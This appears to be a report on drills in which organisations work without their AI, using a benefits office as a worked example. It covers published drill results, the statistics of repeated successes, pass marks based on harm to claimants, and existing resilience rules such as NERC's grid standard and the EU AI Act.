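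One of the few published series of measurements comes from Dropbox, a file-storage company that practises moving its service from one data centre to another. *That time we unplugged a data center to test our disaster readiness* (Hardson-Hurley, Delinger and Pham, 2022) reports that a failed move in May 2020 took the service down for 47 minutes. Dropbox then began running the exercises monthly instead of quarterly. The interruption during each move fell from 8 or 9 minutes in early 2021 to 4 or 5 minutes later that year. Over the programme, stays at the other data centre grew from one hour to more than a month.

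Those figures measure the same task in the same way, but they are weak evidence of whether people got better at it. The company had rewritten the software that carries out the move and automated so many steps that an exercise needed fewer than five people instead of 30.

### Practice, repairs and staff turnover

Drill times may fall because the participants have practised or because the organisation has fixed something. The organisation needs to know which, because it loses the gains from practice when those people leave.

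An organisation can estimate how much of an improvement comes from practice and how much from repairs, such as better guidance, by including some first-time participants in each drill. Suppose an office holds its first drill in spring, and clerks take a median of 60 minutes to reach their first correct decision. In autumn, clerks new to drills take 40 minutes, and clerks who also took part in spring take 25. The newcomers' 20-minute gain probably comes from repairs, and the further 15 minutes gained by the returning clerks probably come from practice. The split is only approximate, because newcomers may have heard about the first drill from colleagues, and new recruits may differ from the clerks who were there in spring.

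The study of simulated patient records used a similar comparison. Trainees who returned for a second simulation noticed more safety problems than first-time participants at any level of training, even when the case was new to them. The researchers concluded that the gain most likely came from the simulation rather than from using the record system between sessions.

Staff turnover can erase such gains quickly. If ten of an office's 20 clerks take part in a yearly drill, and six of the 20 leave each year, about seven of the ten who practised will remain by the next drill. Knight and colleagues found that new nurses didn't know how to use the emergency buzzers. The hospital labelled the buzzers and added them to the training for new staff, and these changes also help everyone who arrives later.

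Turnover can also undo repairs. In the benefits office, the manager's ruling on who approves decisions will last only as long as people remember it, unless somebody writes it into the procedure. Equipment also deteriorates between drills. *From Gaps to Gains*, an abstract by Huizenga and Malecki published by the nursing informatics association ANIA, describes 350 checks of downtime readiness on 43 computers at 17 clinics between January and October 2025. The checks produced 35 requests for technical help.

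According to *Resolving latent safety threats identified through in situ simulation*, some hospital programmes fix most of the threats they find and others fix few. In Knight and colleagues' review, 12 of the 44 threats came back after the hospital had acted on them, half of those because of missing resources. For example, when staff couldn't reach consultants through the switchboard, the hospital gave the nurse in charge a mobile phone with their numbers. A later simulation showed that other essential people weren't on the list. Knight and colleagues did not systematically retest the repairs, and they acknowledge that doing so might have prevented some problems from resurfacing as real incidents two or three years later. An office should therefore give each repair an owner and a deadline, and test it in the next drill.

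There is very little evidence on how quickly people forget what they learned in a drill. *Medication Safety Amid Technological Change* describes a small study in which researchers tested nurses in three rounds as their hospital changed record systems. In the last round, the nurses did at least as well as before on most tasks, but their success rate on a task involving downtime fell to a third of its level in the second round. Forgetting is one possible cause, since nurses rarely use downtime procedures. However, the study wasn't designed to measure forgetting, and the task also involved medicines that patients take only when needed.

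An office can measure for itself how quickly its clerks lose skill after a drill. It could randomly assign them to three groups and test each group once on seeded cases without AI, the first after one month, the second after three and the third after six. Testing the same clerks every time would give them extra practice and hide the loss.

### How much confidence ten successes give

Suppose the office sets a target, such as a time to manual of under an hour, and meets it in all ten drills. Its true failure rate could still be high. If it failed a quarter of the time, it would still have about a 6% chance of meeting the target in all ten.

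The calculation looks for the failure rate at which an unbroken run of successes would happen only 5% of the time. If p is the failure rate and n the number of drills, the chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten drills, p is 25.9%, so the office can say with 95% confidence only that it fails in no more than about 26% of cases. Medical researchers use the same kind of calculation when a small drug trial has produced no harmful effects. It also works for other confidence levels, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out.

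| Drills, all successful | Highest failure rate consistent with them, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |

To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 5%, the office needs 59 drills without a failure. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of no failures would be 5.1% in 58 drills and 4.8% in 59. If one drill fails, the office needs 93 in total. When there are no failures, a common shortcut called the rule of three estimates the upper limit on the failure rate by dividing 3 by the number of trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it only for samples above 30. For ten drills, it would give 30% instead of 26%.

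The office would need almost 15 years to complete 59 drills if it held one every quarter, and almost five years if it held one every month. The calculation would also be valid only if the drills were independent, the failure rate stayed the same and the drills were a fair sample of the outages the office might face. Drills in one organisation rarely meet these conditions.

Repeated drills are seldom independent because the same people take part. Suppose the office always succeeds when one experienced supervisor is on duty and always fails otherwise, and she works 60% of the shifts. If all ten drills fall on her shifts, all ten will succeed, but the office will fail in 40% of real outages, well above the 26% limit calculated by assuming independence.

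The failure rate also changes, partly because the office works to lower it. Earlier drills become less relevant each time the office fixes a problem, loses a staff member, introduces a form or moves a task from the clerks to the AI. An office that replaced its AI model in June and now lets it handle appeals can't use its March drills as evidence about appeals.

Pooling results from several offices helps a little. Ten offices could hold 60 quarterly drills in a year and a half. But if they all use the same form, a fault in it can affect every office at once, so the 60 drills carry less information than 60 independent ones. The pooled figure would also describe the average office and could hide one that always fails.

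Measured times contain more information than a count of successes. Ten results between 20 and 30 minutes are more reassuring than ten between 50 and 59, though both sets meet a one-hour target. The office still can't rule out a rare failure of a kind its drills never included.

### What recurring programmes report

Several organisations repeat their drills, but they publish much more about how many people took part than about how well they did. The drills described here were for the loss of computer systems, so they are a better guide to organising AI-off drills than to their likely results.

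The four outpatient surgery centres of BayCare Health System in Florida hold an unannounced drill every year. In Becker's ASC's *Patient Safety Tool*, an undated article for managers of such centres, BayCare's director of outpatient surgery describes a one-page form with yes/no questions and space for an action plan. The centres fill in the same form after real failures of software, computers or telephones. Comparing the two sets of forms is an easy way to check the drills. If the benefits office records 25 minutes in its drills and 70 minutes in a similar real outage, its staff have probably become better at doing drills than at working without AI.

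Busy staff are more likely to complete the form because it is short. But yes/no answers can't show that a task took 40 minutes last year and 20 this year, so an office should also record how long a few tasks take. The article gives no results from BayCare's drills.

An unannounced yearly drill also becomes easier to predict if it always falls in the same month, or if observers arrive an hour before it. Recognising a drill may do little harm if the aim is to find faults. *IN SITU* (2026), a study of simulations in emergency medicine, found 14 hidden threats in 13 announced sessions and 5 in 5 unannounced ones, almost the same number per session. With so few sessions, the study could easily have missed a real difference, and the comparison doesn't cover response times. Organisers can also disguise a drill. In *No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious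 Diseases*, people posed as patients at New York health centres, and about 95% of participants said afterwards that the drills were plausible.

If AI-off drills are frequent, clerks may also mistake a real outage for another drill and wait for it to end. The supervisor should therefore be able to find out quickly whether it is a drill.

Houston Methodist, a hospital group in Texas, holds quarterly drills for the loss of its patient-record system. Stephenson (2024), the group's chief nursing informatics officer, reports in *Clinical Notes from the CNIO* that the April drill drew 396 responses, the best participation so far. It was also the first drill to cover all areas of the hospitals, which may explain some of the increase. Stephenson doesn't report how quickly or accurately staff worked. In another bulletin, Stephenson asked units to complete their drill forms by 21 April. Such a deadline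 makes it easier for wards to take part, but it may also let them choose a quiet afternoon and judge their own performance.

Requiring frequent drills doesn't ensure that they happen. Kirby and Martin, in *Optimizing Nursing Performance during Electronic Health Record Downtime*, studied a clinic in the American Midwest that required quarterly drills, but only 18% of its departments completed one in the third quarter of 2023. Staff may have been tired of drills, too busy, or unaware of the policy. *Improving clinician downtime preparedness through development of a downtime champion program* reports that participation was also poor at first at the Mayo Clinic. The clinic increased it by training a "downtime champion" in every unit and sending participation figures to managers, but published no figures on how well participants performed.

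Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects internet traffic for other firms, drilled its engineers after two global outages in late 2025. The company secures its internal tools with its own products, so an outage could lock engineers out of the tools they needed to end it. Previously, only a handful of people had emergency access. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, the company created backup access to 18 key services and practised with small teams first. On 7 April 2026, more than 200 people took part in a drill across the engineering department. Cloudflare doesn't report how many of them gained access or how long they took.

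Starting with small teams before running a large drill makes sense for AI-off drills too, because small teams can find problems such as expired passwords before they delay 200 people.

### How often to drill, and at what cost

Drills take up customers' time as well as staff time. The two-hour drill described earlier caused delays for about three and a half hours. The roughly 210 claims that arrived in that time waited an average of 35 minutes longer than usual. Fifty-nine such drills would delay about 12,000 claims. A half-hour delay does little harm to most claimants, but a more impressive statistic is not a good enough reason for the office to impose it.

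Large exercises can also do unplanned damage. Google's yearly event occupied hundreds of engineers and other staff for several days, and some of its tests caused accidental outages and lost revenue. To reduce the harm, Google let teams exempt a service from a test they knew it would fail, provided they recorded a failure. Teams could not skip a test by claiming that a service would pass. The benefits office could adopt the same rule. If a team knows that nobody can decide appeals by hand, it can record a failure and start training people without delaying anyone's appeal.

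Smaller tests save more time. Besides its full exercises, Dropbox tested individual steps, such as moving one database or 1% of its traffic. The benefits office can check logins every month in a few minutes and rehearse a shift change in half an hour. Dropbox could cut the number of people involved because software took over their tasks, but an AI-off drill needs the clerks themselves. The office still needs the drill to find out whether a clerk can decide a claim, because a login test only checks that she can open it.

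The office could therefore check its logins and guidance every month, hold a partial drill each quarter on a different shift, and hold a full drill once a year. It should add a drill after any large change, such as a new AI model or many retirements at once. These intervals are starting points, and the office should shorten them if clerks forget quickly or old faults keep returning. Drills are easier to organise when they are tied to a fixed event. *Electronic health record downtime responses* (Bulson and Brower, 2024) explains that Corewell Health, a hospital group in the American Midwest, holds its quarterly exercises before scheduled upgrades of its record system. This timing gives staff practice when they are most likely to need it, but also lets them predict the date.

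Drills also take time and patience, and staff may stop trying if they report the same broken form every quarter. Bentley and colleagues told participants what the hospital had done about the threats they found, to encourage them to take part again. The benefits office could start each drill by showing the clerks what it has repaired since the last one. If it has repaired nothing, it should postpone the drill until it has, because another drill would mostly find the same faults.

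## Setting a pass mark

A drill measures the benefits office's time to manual, rate of correct work, backlog and error rate. The office should set limits for judging these results before the drill, as it does for the stop rule. The proposal for 72 hours without AI started from a round number. An office can instead start from the harm that late and wrong decisions do to claimants, and use that to work out how much delay and error it can allow.

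### Working back from the harm

Suppose the office sends its last payments of the week to the bank at 2:00 p.m. on Friday. Anyone whose claim is still waiting then gets no money until Monday. The AI fails for all eight hours of Thursday but is working again when the office opens at 9:00 on Friday, so staff have five hours to empty the queue. With the AI, they complete 40 more claims an hour than arrive, so they can clear a backlog of 200:

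backlog limit = hours until the harm occurs × spare capacity once the AI is back

Each claim above 200 leaves another household without money over the weekend.

The limit applies if staff reconcile their records and check the AI on Thursday evening. If they do this in the first hour of Friday instead, 60 new claims arrive before anyone completes one, only four hours remain, and the limit drops to 100.

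A backlog limit doesn't protect people who can't wait until Friday. The office wants to decide urgent claims within an hour, but a new claim takes about an hour by hand, so clerks would miss that target for many people even if they started at once. Drilling won't fix this. The office could make a small emergency payment after a quick identity check and decide the full claim later. It can find problems like this by working out its limits before it switches anything off.

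The tolerable error rate depends on how many mistakes the office can correct or absorb. In the eight-hour drill described earlier, clerks decided about 240 claims. With the usual mix, about 228 would be valid and 12 ineligible. Suppose the office can reverse six wrong refusals before Friday's payments and can afford to pay five ineligible claims. Clerks may then wrongly refuse at most six valid claims (2.6%) and must catch at least seven ineligible ones (58%).

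A team that catches 50% of ineligible claims and wrongly refuses 5% of valid ones fails on both counts. Becoming stricter or more lenient won't help, because either change makes one of the two rates worse. The team has to get better at telling the two kinds of claim apart, which means raising its d' from 1.645 to about 2.15.

The backlog limit also determines how long the office can manage without AI. If nobody processed claims manually, 60 new claims an hour would bring the backlog to the limit of 200 in 3 hours and 20 minutes. In the eight-hour drill, the clerks' work doubled that time to 6 hours and 40 minutes, but the office still reached the limit before the drill ended.

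### Why a backlog of 240 fails

The drill ended with 240 claims waiting, 40 over the limit. The office can calculate which improvements would have brought it within the limit.

| What changes | Correct decisions in eight hours | Backlog | Result against a limit of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: no decisions in the first hour, 40 an hour for three hours, then 30 an hour for four | 240 | 240 | Fails |
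| Time to manual falls from 60 to 30 minutes | 260 | 220 | Fails |
| Clerks hold 40 an hour to the end of the shift | 280 | 200 | Passes |
| Both | 300 | 180 | Passes |

Starting half an hour earlier adds 20 decisions, while completing ten more claims an hour for the last four hours adds 40. To gain 40 decisions by starting earlier, the clerks would have to produce 40 correct decisions an hour from the moment the AI failed.

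Managers in this office would do better to find out why output fell after lunch than to concentrate on the slow start, which they may do because everyone remembers an hour in which nothing went out. If the clerks were tired, an extra break or a few borrowed staff might be enough. If they had run out of easy claims, the office could never have sustained 40 an hour, and it needs more people or a simpler procedure.

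A backlog of exactly 200 leaves no margin. If 63 claims an hour arrived instead of 60, the same work would leave 224 waiting. The office should therefore try to make both improvements and treat a narrow pass as a reason to repeat the drill.

The pass mark is separate from the stop rule, which protects claimants during the drill. An office with a backlog limit of 200 might stop a live drill at 90, because it has no right to cause as much delay in an exercise as it would accept in an emergency. It would then have to use partial drills and simulations to estimate how the rest of the day would have gone.

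### Short outages and long ones

If clerks work at a steady rate once they have started, the backlog at the end of an outage is

backlog = aT − r(T − m) = (a − r)T + rm

Here, a is the number of claims arriving each hour, r is the number of correct decisions each hour, T is the length of the outage in hours, and m is the time to manual in hours. The formula applies when T is at least m. The slow start adds rm claims to the backlog once, and the gap between arrivals and decisions adds a − r claims for every hour of the outage.

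The table uses 60 arrivals an hour, 40 decisions an hour and a time to manual of one hour.

| Length of outage | Backlog | Claims saved by halving the time to manual | Claims saved by raising the rate from 40 to 50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 hours | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| 8 hours | 200 | 20 | 70 |
| 40 hours (one working week) | 840 | 20 | 390 |

The two improvements save the same number of claims in a three-hour outage. In Wu's register of AI failures, disruptions of one to 24 hours lasted about 3.6 hours on average, so an office preparing for a typical one should work on both improvements. It should put almost all its effort into the rate if it is preparing for something like the 19-day loss of Fable 5.

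If clerks decide fewer claims than arrive, the backlog will exceed any limit in a long enough outage, however short the time to manual. At 1.5 claims an hour each, the office would need 40 clerks to keep up with the 60 arriving each hour, twice as many as it has. If an outage is shorter than the time to manual, the clerks' rate makes no difference because the AI returns before they start working by hand. In a half-hour outage, 30 claims would arrive, and the office could clear them in 45 minutes once the AI was back.

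### What existing rules measure

Some industries already have rules about losing a control room, a computer system or a skill. These rules show what a regulator can demand in practice, though none was written for offices that lose access to AI.

The rule closest to the two measures in this example covers the control centres that balance electricity supply and demand. *Loss of Control Center Functionality* (EOP-008-2) is a standard from NERC, which sets reliability rules for the North American grid. FERC, the US energy regulator, has approved it, and it is also mandatory in British Columbia. It requires operators to have a plan that gets their backup fully working within two hours of losing the main control centre. Every year they must test the plan, record how long the transition took and run the backup for at least two continuous hours.

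NERC also grades violations by severity. Failing to document the test gets the lowest grade, failing to measure the transition time gets the second highest, and running the backup for less than half an hour gets the highest. The violations listed for the test don't include a transition that takes too long, even though the plan itself has to meet the two-hour limit.

The grid test would not show whether staff can work without their tools. The loss is simulated, and the operators switch to backup computers that must have their own monitoring, control and alarms. The equivalent for the benefits office would be switching to a second AI. Two hours is also too short to include most shift changes.

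US rules for nuclear reactor operators measure practice and skill instead. *Operators' Licenses*, in the eCFR (the government's online text of its regulations) as of 16 July 2026, requires an operator at a power plant to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to stay active. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant and all shift handover procedures, before working alone again. Every operator must also pass an operating test each year. According to Gan and Gan, airline pilots similarly need three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

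Seven 8-hour shifts a quarter average just over four hours a week. If the benefits office adopted this minimum, it would have to specify that clerks spend those hours deciding claims without AI. The reactor rule counts all time on duty, even when automation is doing most of the work, so the same wording would let clerks count hours spent approving AI drafts.

The reactor training rules come closer to an AI-off drill. They require operators to practise controlling the steam generators or their water supply manually every year, and handling a failure of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction every two years. Operators can practise on a simulator, and the regulator may approve a different programme if the plant has based it on an analysis of the job. The rules test individuals' skills but set no overall limit on how long a crew may take to recover.

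The US nuclear regulator may soon change its rules on operators' licences. Its slides listed them among the regulations it was revising and gave April as the expected date for a proposal (NRC, 2026). By 1 September, that date had moved to 14 September, with a final rule planned for 31 March 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

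British financial regulators come closest to basing limits on harm. Their operational resilience rules require banks, insurers and some other firms to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, meaning the most disruption the service can undergo before it causes intolerable harm to customers or the market. Firms must express this as a length of time and can add other measures, such as the number of payments affected. Since the end of March 2025, they have had to be able to stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. They must test this, but can do some of the testing on paper. A bank could satisfy the rules by using a second computer system, without any manual work.

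The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, also focuses on time. Firms must set a target for how quickly each function recovers and test their continuity plans at least once a year. For important functions that depend on an outside technology supplier, they need a tested plan for leaving that supplier. A bank that rents an AI model for such a function would normally have to include the model in its plans. But the law is mainly about restoring or replacing technology, so a bank can comply without measuring how many loan applications its staff could decide by hand.

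US hospitals that treat Medicare patients must hold two emergency exercises a year under federal rules last revised substantially in 2019. One is normally a full-scale exercise with other local organisations, or a smaller practical exercise if that isn't possible. The other can be a tabletop exercise. The hospital must analyse its response and update its plan, but the rules don't set a time limit or a minimum amount of work, and they don't require either exercise to simulate a computer failure.

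### What AI rules require

The EU AI Act has the most directly relevant requirements for the benefits office, because it classifies AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. In the 2024 wording, overseers must be able to decide not to use the system, override its output, and stop it safely with a button or something similar.

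Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that neither article specifies how those people should keep their competence when AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they are competent to work for a period without the AI.

These requirements don't apply yet. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, including those for benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

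The benefits office may have even longer, until 2 August 2030, the deadline for systems intended for public authorities, if its AI is on the market before December 2027 and nobody significantly changes the design. The European Parliament and Council also told the European Commission to write guidelines on applying both articles, and these could recommend drills without a change in the law.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives the most specific instructions in *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks*, its guidance for customers that run AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). It recommends listing every critical process that depends on agents and writing manual instructions for the most important ones first. These manual instructions should include the logins staff need, how long each task should take and when to return the work to the agents.

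The guidance also gives examples of triggers for switching to manual work, such as an error rate above 50% for 15 minutes or a complete failure lasting five minutes. Either would have helped the clerks who spent the first minutes of an outage refreshing their screens. AWS recommends a tabletop exercise every quarter and a full drill twice a year, in which staff practise the manual procedures on a copy of the system that doesn't affect customers. The advice is optional, and it sets no minimum for how fast staff should work or how long they should be able to keep up that pace.

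| Rule or guidance | Limit on time | Amount of work | Practice or skill | Required or recommended test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American grid standard | Two hours to reach full backup | Two continuous hours on the backup | Certified operators | Yearly, with a simulated loss |
| US reactor operators | None for a whole crew | None | Shifts each quarter and set exercises | Yearly operating test, with simulators allowed |
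| UK impact tolerances | Each firm sets its own | Optional measure | None for manual work | Severe but plausible scenarios |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Each firm sets recovery times | None for manual work | None for manual work | Yearly test of continuity plans |
| US hospital exercises | None | None | None for manual work | Two exercises a year, one of which can be a discussion |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | None | None | Competent, trained overseers | No test without AI |
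| Amazon's guidance | Expected time for each task | None | Staff carry out manual steps | Two full drills a year, away from live work |

None of these AI rules requires a live test of work without AI, and no AI law elsewhere seems to either. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes a wider pattern that this fits, in which official policies on AI for power, water and other critical infrastructure set broad conditions but rarely turn them into detailed procedures. Voluntary technical standards go further, and one from the International Organization for Standardization covers transferring control from AI and verifying that the transfer works. But a successful transfer shows only how quickly people can take over, not how much correct work they do afterwards.

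### Alternatives to working by hand

An organisation needs to keep harm within its limits. Having people who can do the AI's work is one way to do this, but it isn't always necessary, and another method may be cheaper or safer.

For an office whose AI provider fails often, the obvious choice is to add a second, but how much this helps depends on whether the two fail independently. Suppose each is unavailable for 1% of the office's 2,000 working hours a year, or 20 hours. If the failures are independent, both will be down at the same time for about 12 minutes a year, and maintaining manual capacity for that would waste money. But if a tenth of the first provider's downtime has a cause that also disables the second, the office will have no AI for about two hours a year, perhaps all at once.

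Two AI systems can fail for the same reason, and the shared cause is easy to miss. Products from different companies may run on the same underlying model or in the same data centre. When a large provider fails, its customers may all switch to the same competitor and overload it. The government order in June 2026 left customers with other models to use, but another order could cover several developers. The two systems may also make the same mistakes, for instance if both misapply a new benefit rule. NERC requires that a control centre and its backup not depend on each other, and the benefits office could write the same condition into its contracts.

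The office also has to test switching to the second AI. Instructions written for one model may work badly with another, and the second provider may not have permission to handle claimants' data. The office should measure how long it takes to get a first correct decision from the second AI and how many it can produce in an hour. A pass shows that the office can cope with losing one provider, but not that it can cope with losing both.

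Postponing work costs less and suits tasks that can wait. The office could stop summarising meetings for a month and harm almost nobody. It could also extend by a month every award due for renewal. Renewals make up half of the 60 claims arriving each hour, so clerks would have only 30 new claims an hour to decide. Each claim takes a clerk an hour, so 20 clerks would decide 20 an hour. After an eight-hour outage with a one-hour start-up delay, 100 new claims would be waiting, which is half the limit of 200.

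The extension would give some people another month's money after their circumstances had changed, and the 240 postponed renewals would come due a month later. The office could process them in six hours if the AI was back by then, but otherwise they would add to that month's work.

Suspending the service makes sense when bad work would do more harm than no work. A website that offers general advice about benefits could close its chatbot for a week and list a telephone number instead, but an office that pays people's rent can't close for that long. A hospital can send ambulances elsewhere only if nearby hospitals have room, and they may not if they rely on the same AI.

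People can't do some tasks by hand. Sharma and Pursiainen give the example of balancing an electricity network within milliseconds. People are too slow to do this, so a drill that asked them to try would be pointless. Operators need an automatic safety system that doesn't use AI, and a drill should test whether that system takes over and whether people can run the network in the reduced state it leaves.

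| Alternative | When the office doesn't need manual capacity | When it fails along with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Second AI provider | The providers share no important cause of failure and the office has tested the switch | Both use the same model or data centre, or one order or overload affects both |
| Postponing work | The AI returns before waiting does harm, and the office can catch up | The outage outlasts the deadline, or postponed work comes due while the AI is still off |
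| Suspending the service | People can wait or go elsewhere | Other organisations have lost the same AI |
| Automatic system without AI | It can do the essential work safely | It needs data, logins or networks that the failed AI supplied |

### Whether the law should set a minimum

The main argument for a legal minimum is that organisations don't bear most of the harm when they fail. If the benefits office refuses a valid claim, the claimant goes without rent money, while the office may have to deal with an appeal. She also can't take her claim to a better-prepared office. In the simulation by Gan and Gan, an organisation that bears less than about 6% of the harm from missed errors spends nothing on keeping its staff skilled. The threshold falls to about 3% if the same amount of downtime comes in longer stretches, because skill becomes more useful. These figures depend on invented costs, but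 organisations that bear little of the harm do have less reason to keep their staff skilled.

Fines or compensation could make an organisation pay for more of the harm, but they might not be enough. In a simulation, even an organisation that paid for all of the harm let its staff's skills fade. The arrangement with the lowest average cost may not provide a minimum level of service during every failure, so a government that wants that minimum has to require it directly.

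A uniform requirement for manual work would be expensive, however. The benefits office would need 20 more clerks to handle every claim by hand indefinitely, and they could cost more than the AI saves. The requirement would also be useless for the electricity network and excessive for meeting summaries. Organisations might fail to comply, as most departments did at the clinic that required quarterly drills, or comply in name only by testing their best staff on a quiet morning.

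A better law would limit the harm and leave the method to the organisation, as the British rules do for finance, but add a yearly practical test like the grid's. For the benefits office, the law might require that an eight-hour loss of AI not delay anyone's payment past the weekend. The office could meet this with clerks, a second provider, automatic extensions or a combination. If it relied on clerks, it would have to report its time to manual, its hourly rate of correct decisions and its results on seeded cases. If it relied on a second provider, it would have to show that the two providers didn't share a data centre or a model, and carry out the switch as a test.

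The law should require some manual capacity where people would come to serious harm within hours without AI and no independent alternative exists. For the benefits office, that could mean enough clerks on each shift to make emergency payments without AI, which is a far smaller task than deciding 60 claims an hour. Regulators should try the rule on a few organisations first, because hardly any published drill results exist to base the numbers on.
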